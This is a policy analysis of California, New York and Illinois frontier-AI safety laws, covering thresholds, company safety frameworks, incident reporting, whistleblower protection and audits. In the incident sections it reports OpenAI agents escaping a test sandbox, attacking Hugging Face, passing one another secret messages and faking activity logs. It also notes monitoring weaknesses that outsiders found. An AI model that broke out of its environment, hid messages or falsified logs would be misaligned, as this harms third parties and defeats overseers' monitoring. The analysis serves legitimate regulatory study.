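The main argument for these tests is that they spare small firms. California's legislators said in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The estimated $140 million cost of reaching the threshold suggests that they mostly succeeded, since a small business would not spend that much unintentionally. But the protection weakens as computing gets cheaper and as inflation reduces the real value of the fixed $500 million figure.

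Supporters also say that size is easy to check, which is true for the developer and for an inspector with access to its records. It is harder for everyone else, as Epoch AI's "Speculative" label shows, and none of the three acts requires developers to publish their operation counts.

The tests therefore work reasonably well as a first filter. A legislature could keep the compute threshold and let an agency add smaller models that show dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission designate models below that level.

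### How the thresholds can change

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consult academics, industry and open-source developers, among others. It must also consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. If the federal government adopts its own definition, the department must align with it as far as the law's purposes allow.

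New York and Illinois require less. From 2028, the New York office that runs the RAISE Act must include any recommended updates in its yearly report. It can also issue regulations, including additional reporting requirements, but the act does not let it replace the numbers in the definitions. The Illinois act, published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the state's emergency management agency to begin similar reports by 1 January 2029. According to a summary from the Illinois General Assembly, a separate Illinois bill, also called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, would have directed the state's technology department to review the definitions specifically.

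In all three states, changing either threshold requires a new statute. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold, which would have been faster but given officials more power over who had to comply. If the three legislatures update their acts separately, a company could count as a frontier developer in one state but not in another.

Raising the compute threshold would not solve the problem for long. In Epoch AI's median projection, models above 10^27 operations appear only about a year later than those above 10^26, and more than 100 of them exist by 2030. A higher threshold would also exclude more of the smaller, efficient models that already worry critics.

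## Safety frameworks that companies write and the state enforces

Under all three acts, a large frontier developer must follow the safety framework it has written and published. The state does not approve the framework in advance, but the attorney general can sue the developer for breaking a commitment in it, even though the developer was largely free to leave that commitment out.

### What a framework must contain

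SB 53 lists ten subjects. Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a framework must describe how the developer approaches:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results of those tests;
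- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- organising its internal governance so that staff carry all this out;
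- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

These items list subjects to cover but set no standards to meet. One developer could set its threshold for biological risk at a model that helps a student grow a known pathogen, and another at a model that can design a new one. Both would have described their approach. A promise to use outside testers at the company's discretion would probably also satisfy the item on outside parties.

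The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The act does not define "material" or specify which version the developer must follow before it publishes the new one. Suppose a developer raises a threshold on 1 March and on 2 March releases a model that would have crossed the old threshold. It might not have to publish the new threshold until 31 March. A court might hold the developer to the published version in the meantime.

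New York's and Illinois's laws use largely the same wording as California's, and differ mainly in their later start dates and in how they are supervised. Illinois will rely on a yearly outside audit to check whether a developer followed its framework, whereas California relies on company disclosures, whistleblowers and investigations by the attorney general.

### What companies publish at each release

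A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, while a transparency report covers one. The developer must publish the report before or when it releases the model. Besides the basic facts that every frontier developer gives, a large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that companies such as OpenAI already publish with new models.

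An outsider can then compare what the company promised with what it did, though only from summaries. The company may also redact information to the extent needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

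SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

This exception applies only to the ban on false statements. A company that sincerely and reasonably but mistakenly believes it followed its framework does not break that ban by saying so, but it has still failed to follow the framework.

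### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the act took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

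OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous abilities by level. A "High" level in cybersecurity means roughly that a model could help cause significant harm through cyberattacks. For large-scale use of such models inside the company, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

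OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project argued that the label alone triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

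OpenAI replied that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card. Under that clarification, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgment.

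The dispute is therefore about whether High cyber ability alone was enough to require the safeguards. If it was, and the safeguards were missing, OpenAI broke its framework. If the model also had to show long-range autonomy, OpenAI complied, provided its judgement about autonomy was sound. The Midas Project doubted that judgement too, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led global tests of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

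The clarification is also awkward for OpenAI because it appeared in the release document for the model in question. If it changed the framework, SB 53 may have required OpenAI to provide a modified framework and a justification. If it only explained the framework, the older text must already support OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the older text was unambiguous.

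But OpenAI stated its reading openly when it released the model. It would also be perverse to punish a company for treating a model as High out of caution when it could have waited for proof. A court would have to interpret a technical document that the defendant wrote. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a framework is not a contract, and courts tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties.

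No court has had to decide the question. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. In July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack in September and then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

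On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 forbids similar conduct, but the complaint's caption does not cite it. The state brought its two claims under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

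### How much companies reveal when they revise a framework

The Midas Project could make its accusation because it could compare a published promise with a published report. Such comparisons become harder if a company changes its promise without readers noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often that happens.

Zhu's study covers the 12 developers that published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It draws on 43 versions of those frameworks and on every changelog, marked-up copy or announcement in which a company explained a revision. Seven developers had published more than one numbered or dated version. Together they made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced 12 of those revisions in detail.

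For each revision, the method was to list every commitment in the older version and look for its counterpart in the newer one. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but renumbering a section did not. The last step was to check whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

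Microsoft's framework shows why direction matters. The company used to promise a discussion of possible improvements every six months, and since February 2026 it has promised one at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader learns that the schedule changed but not that the discussions may now be half as frequent. Zhu counted this as partially announced. (It also suggests that a legal minimum can pull a company's practice down, since SB 53 requires only a yearly review.)

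The study gives two rates, depending on how it treats such cases:

strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) / material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / material changes

Companies had published some explanation for eight of the 12 revisions. These contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate counts both groups and is 64% (252/392). The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30% (118/392).

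| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
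| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |

The 12-item changelog for the second version of OpenAI's framework omits some changes, including one to its commitment on outside testing. In the first version, OpenAI promised to continue giving researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but the second kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation.

xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them. In June 2026 it made 44 material changes, including replacing a numerical condition for releasing a model (that it be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test) with a general promise to judge whether risks were acceptable. SB 53 was in force by then, and it gave xAI 30 days to publish a justification if those changes amounted to a material modification. Zhu found no justification, though one may exist.

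Across all 12 revisions, companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of the 306 existing commitments they changed, or 75%. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48%. Neither percentage is weighted by importance, and a new reporting procedure might not make up for a lost promise to pause training.

Companies were also less forthcoming about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict rate, they failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient rate, the figures are 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Companies therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but described weakenings more vaguely. That could be deliberate, or the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have added.

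The classification is the weakest part of the study. A Claude model did much of the first round, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the sample. No second person classified the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to about 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models then classified a sample and produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under the study's own codes. The finding that companies do not fully explain most of their changes is therefore fairly solid, but the share they leave out altogether is much less certain.

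SB 53 has produced no visible improvement so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five since. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. The law also requires companies only to justify a revision, not to list what they changed.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has had a voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. In December 2025 it announced a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. Keeping two documents probably gives a company more control over which of its promises have legal force.

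One promise became vaguer when it moved from Anthropic's voluntary policy into its legal compliance framework. The policy had called for plans to audit the company's security, and expected these to include sample checks of its controls and tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that passage. According to Zhu, the nearest equivalent is now in the compliance framework, under which security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The state may find the new promise easier to enforce, but it commits Anthropic to less.

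Anthropic has revised the compliance framework three times. Its changelog lists these changes:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised risk tiers in all four risk categories; added early tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons |
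| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again |

The changelog gives reasons, such as making a threshold track the relevant threat more closely, but does not show whether each threshold went up or down. A higher threshold lets a model become more capable before the safeguards apply. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic had taken the three earlier versions off its website by the time Zhu collected the documents. SB 53 requires a company to publish a modified framework but not to keep the old one online.

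Anthropic does better with its voluntary policy. For five of the policy's eight revisions, it has published marked-up copies that show every edit. For the revision that Zhu traced, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries fully identified only three. Version 3.0, the largest revision, had no marked-up copy. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause training unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. It did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

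### Can a company simply lower its target?

A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can legally remove it from its framework by publishing the new version with a reason for the change. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that under SB 53 a company has to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that companies write the standards by which others grade them.

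Some companies could weaken their safeguards without rewriting their frameworks. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If every developer had a clause like OpenAI's, one careless release could lead them all to weaken their safeguards while still following their frameworks.

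Supporters of the law reply that companies can no longer lower their standards in private. Buyers, employees and legislators can read the frameworks and respond. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill followed the "trust but verify" approach of Governor Newsom's expert group.

Buyers have the weakest reason to do so. A bank that noticed an AI company had dropped a safeguard could require it by contract. But most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of the company that caused it, so customers have little reason to pay for the victims' protection.

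Employees know much more, including whether the company really ran a test or switched on a safeguard, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations. When a company lawfully lowers a threshold, there is no violation to report, so the law protects them only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger.

Legislators can change the rules, and some have been asked to. In August 2026 OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The following month, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models. Both requests came after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so they are little evidence of whether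 a weaker framework would by itself prompt anyone to act.

Meta's 2026 revision shows the limits of disclosure, even when it works. Meta previously would not release a model externally if it reached the high-risk threshold, but the new version allows release given strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's changelog openly records the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations," but SB 53 gives the state no power to reject it.

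A ban on weakening frameworks would also have drawbacks. Companies sometimes set a threshold badly and need to correct it, and if they could never withdraw a promise, they would promise as little as possible from the start.

Zhu proposes a smaller change: requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy would satisfy the proposal, though it might not make the direction of each change clear. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, but a company could meet that with a line as vague as Microsoft's. Listing the changes would take very little work, since a company's staff must already know what they edited. The list would make a lower target easy to see, but making it unlawful would require a minimum standard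 set by the legislature or an agency.

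## Incident reports and confidential risk summaries

Frameworks and transparency reports describe what a developer plans to do and what it has tested. All three states rely on developers to report what goes wrong afterwards. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report events that meet the legal definition of a critical safety incident, but no others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that the break-in did not meet the definition.

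### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts an event as a critical safety incident if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury; or
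- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York and Illinois define the term identically.

The definition requires that harm has already happened, except in the deception clause. For stolen weights and loss of control, one injury is enough. For a catastrophic risk, Arnold and Llerena read the act as requiring 50-plus casualties or $1 billion in damage. They object that governments would hear about a disaster of that size anyway.

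Suppose a thief steals the weights of the world's most capable model and posts them online. The developer doesn't have to report the theft at that point. If a criminal uses the copy to disrupt a hospital six months later and the disruption injures a patient, the theft becomes reportable, but a warning is much less useful by then.

### From discovery to the yearly report

In California, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Developers and members of the public can submit them through a confidential online portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. A report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. This would probably fit in a paragraph. A developer that learns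 more later may amend its report but does not have to.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency |
| General deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First yearly report by the state | 1 January 2027 | 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

For an incident discovered at noon on 1 March, the New York and Illinois deadlines would fall at noon on 4 March and the California deadline on 16 March. Once all three duties apply in 2027, a developer that operates nationwide will probably have to meet the shorter deadline. State officials will receive reports sooner, but the developer's engineers may not yet know what went wrong. In the European Union, the deadline depends on the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,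 2026) describes limits of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

California also requires developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But this duty covers only critical safety incidents, which usually means that someone has already been hurt. If an escaped agent were interfering with a hospital's equipment but had not yet injured anyone, the 24-hour duty would apply only if the deception clause also applied.

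Cal OES must review the reports that developers submit and may review those from the public. It may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security. SB 53 does not give the office power to demand a developer's logs, question its engineers or order it to fix anything.

The public sees very little of this because the act exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act. Legislators found that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Cal OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so Cal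 OES will find it hard to describe an unusual incident without revealing which company was involved, and the first report may contain little more than a count of incidents.

Even that number would help. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

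### The Hugging Face breach, element by element

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing its models' hacking ability internally, with its usual safety filters switched off and the models confined to an isolated environment. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable, unreleased model escaped that environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently for help with the test.

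On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. METR reported in late August that around 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. According to Mission Local, the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

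No deaths or injuries are known, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion, so only the deception clause of the definition could apply. The AI Incident Database collects reports from Reuters and Wired of further victims, including a customer of the computing company Modal Labs, but the number of victims doesn't matter unless someone is hurt or the losses are far larger. If the agents had disabled a hospital's systems and injured one patient, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control, whether or not the agents had deceived anyone.

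A breach must satisfy every element of the deception clause. The first element is a frontier model. OpenAI's leading models very probably exceed 10^26 training operations, and the clause also covers unreleased models.

That model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. METR's finding about the logs resolves much of that uncertainty. In an article listed in Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Reuters likewise reported that the agents tried to cover their tracks.

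The deception must also have served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. An agent that forced its way out of the test environment overcame a control, but by force rather than deception. If it then faked a log so that OpenAI's monitors would miss the escape, that meets the requirement. If it faked the log only to look more successful on the test, the case is weaker. To settle this, a lawyer would need to know which logs the agents changed, when they changed them, and whether OpenAI's monitoring relied on those logs.

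The deceptive behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Other evaluations are not excluded, since legislators who wanted to exclude everything that happens during testing could have left out the words "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack targets inside a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also think this element is arguably met.

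The most doubtful element is the last, that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm, and that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than a mass-casualty event. But the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale.

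SB 53 doesn't specify whether "materially increased" refers to a relative or an absolute increase in risk. Suppose an expert put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from such agents at 1 in 10,000 before the breach and 1 in 2,000 after learning of it. The estimate has risen fivefold, but only to 0.05%. It is also unclear whether the incident must itself make a catastrophe more likely, or whether it is enough for it to reveal that the risk was higher than people had thought.

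Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, about two weeks before METR published its evidence about the logs. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why the deception clause did not apply to this breach. The evidence from August brings the breach closer to the definition than Snow's answer suggested, though a court could still side with OpenAI on the last element.

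OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. Neither OpenAI nor Cal OES appears to have said publicly whether those communications included a report under SB 53. Such reports are exempt from the Public Records Act, so outsiders cannot find out by requesting the file. If the breach was reportable, the deadline was 5 August at the latest, 15 days after OpenAI's announcement. The deadline fell weeks before METR's report, but OpenAI had its own logs throughout.

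State Senator Scott Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The bill would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, even if the incident involved no deception or injury. Wiener is probably right, but OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach demonstrably increased that risk.

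### Summaries of risk from internal use

The breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A developer's staff may use such models for months before anyone else does, so SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and explains in writing.

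Wiener told fellow legislators that an earlier version would have made developers publish these assessments, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript. Under the final act they are confidential, like incident reports, but with tighter limits. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that lets the office share incident reports with the legislature and the federal government does not mention the summaries, and the yearly public report need not cover them. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions hard to understand because, they argue, federal agencies are better placed than a state office to act on a threat to national security.

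The act also doesn't specify what a summary must contain, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out. They propose a list of disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Among other things, developers would state:

- what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to those doing sensitive work;
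- whether the models typically work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human direction;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews;
- whether staff have tested if a model can fool the systems that monitor it.

Some of these answers are numbers, so a regulator could track them from one summary to the next. If a company's agents went from working unsupervised for ten minutes to two days, Cal OES would have a reason to ask questions before anything went wrong.

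Charnock and colleagues would also include publicly available models that a company uses for sensitive internal work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. This is sensible because a flaw in a released model could damage the next model the company uses it to train.

Developers have reasons to resist disclosure. Details of computing use could reveal a new model to competitors months early, and news that one company was automating its research could push others to hurry. A description of the monitoring system could help an attacker or a misbehaving model get around it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outside experts. They cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. This is good evidence that outsiders with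 access can find problems, but weaker evidence that a state office would find them by reading a written summary.

The duty also depends on the developer making an assessment, and the act sets no minimum standard for one. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company in this position has an incentive to assess less often or less thoroughly.

### Employees as a second source

If a company wrongly decides that an event is not reportable, its own safety staff are the people most likely to know. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific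 and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

This standard matters when the definition is unclear. An engineer who reasonably believed that the Hugging Face breach was reportable, and that OpenAI had failed to report it, would be protected even if a court later disagreed about the law.

Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets employees report anonymously. They must update the reporting employee every month on the investigation. They must also pass reports and responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

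If a developer punishes an employee for making a report, the employee can sue. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. A court can order the developer to stop the punishment while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

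The protection leaves out many people who might notice a problem, including data-centre technicians and engineers who work on ordinary products. California's general whistleblower law still covers them when they report violations. The list of recipients omits both journalists and Cal OES, although Cal OES's portal accepts incident reports from anyone.

Illinois will have similar protections from 2027, but New York's act has none. California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised report on employee disclosures, also starting on 1 January 2027. If employees describe many serious events that year and Cal OES counts none, legislators will have reason to suspect that the definition is too narrow or that companies are not complying.

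### Counting incidents and counting emissions

An AI developer files an incident report only after it notices an event, investigates it and decides that it meets a complicated definition. A factory can calculate its emissions from fuel records without judging whether each tonne matters. SB 53 does not require developers to confirm that they had no incidents. If Cal OES receives no incident reports from a company all year, the company may have had no incidents, or it may have missed them, judged them not reportable or hidden them.

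A company can easily miss an incident. In July, after OpenAI announced its accident, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that someone had connected the test environments to the internet by mistake and that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). These events probably fell outside the deception clause, but without OpenAI's announcement they would have gone unnoticed for longer. California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents may never have to report them.

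Automated monitoring detects only some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also find no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although other dangerous industries routinely use them as warnings.

Even complete honesty would not make the yearly totals easy to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate a raw count into three factors. In simplified form,

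number of reports = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share reported

Suppose a company's agents work 100 million hours in a year, with one incident per 10 million hours, and the company reports half of them. Cal OES receives five reports. The next year the agents work 300 million hours, the incident rate falls to one per 20 million hours, and better monitoring raises the reported share to 80%. Cal OES now receives 12 reports, even though the incident rate has halved.

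Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and several victims, and the state could reasonably record it as one event or as many. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they searched a public database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a single entry can describe thousands of conversations, so their estimate of the number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

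The internal-use summaries could work more like emissions reporting, because companies already have to send them on a schedule. A legislature could require companies to report in each summary how many hours agents worked and how often an agent left its permitted environment, whether or not it caused harm. Cal OES could then calculate the rate of these incidents and compare it over time. Companies would still differ in how hard they looked for incidents, so the rate would need outside checks.

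### Who could widen the definition

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report stolen model weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as other events that reveal unexpected abilities or failed safeguards. For most incidents, a developer could send a brief notice while it dealt with the problem and a fuller account later. Agencies would have the power to investigate and to adjust the rules as they learned more.

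Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting duty would burden both companies and the agencies that read the reports, and researchers still disagree about whether a report should explain an incident's causes or only flag it for investigation. A state office with few AI specialists could miss an important warning among hundreds of trivial ones. But that is a weak objection to requiring reports of stolen model weights, because such thefts should be rare and a developer can describe one in a few lines.

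A spokesperson for Governor Newsom defended SB 53, telling Mission Local that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act's main mechanism for updates is the California Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions, but the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* shows that this review does not cover critical safety incidents. Public comments for the first review also closed on 1 June, weeks before the breach.

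The California legislature would therefore have to amend the definition. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025* was set for 27 October, after OpenAI had itself asked for a stronger law. New York may be able to move faster, because its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

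## Audits, penalties and who can bring a case

California officials learn about a developer mainly from documents the developer writes. From 2028, Illinois will also require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has kept its promises. A developer that has broken them can be fined, but the highest fine for a safety violation in any of the three states is $3 million, and only a state's attorney general can seek a fine.

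### Who may audit in Illinois

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result.

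These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in the company it audits. They are less clear about whether an auditor can also sell consulting services to the developer, because the act does not define "financial interest". The auditor's staff could also take jobs at the developer right after signing the report. The auditor must, however, disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

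Illinois does not license auditors or make developers change them, though California's air board does both for emissions verifiers.

The small number of clients makes this problem worse. Akerman, a law firm, estimates that the act covers perhaps a dozen companies. If three audit firms shared 12 developers equally, each would lose a quarter of its business under the act when a client left. That gives an auditor a reason to be lenient, even though its fee for any one audit is fixed.

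### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The developer can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or banning note-taking. These rules protect secrets valuable to a competitor or thief, but an auditor who cannot copy anything will find it harder to compare hundreds of test records. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to question staff or run the model.

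The audit clause covers compliance only with the section that contains it, although Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole act. That section includes the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on false statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor therefore doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident, though it might notice a missing report while checking how the framework handles incidents.

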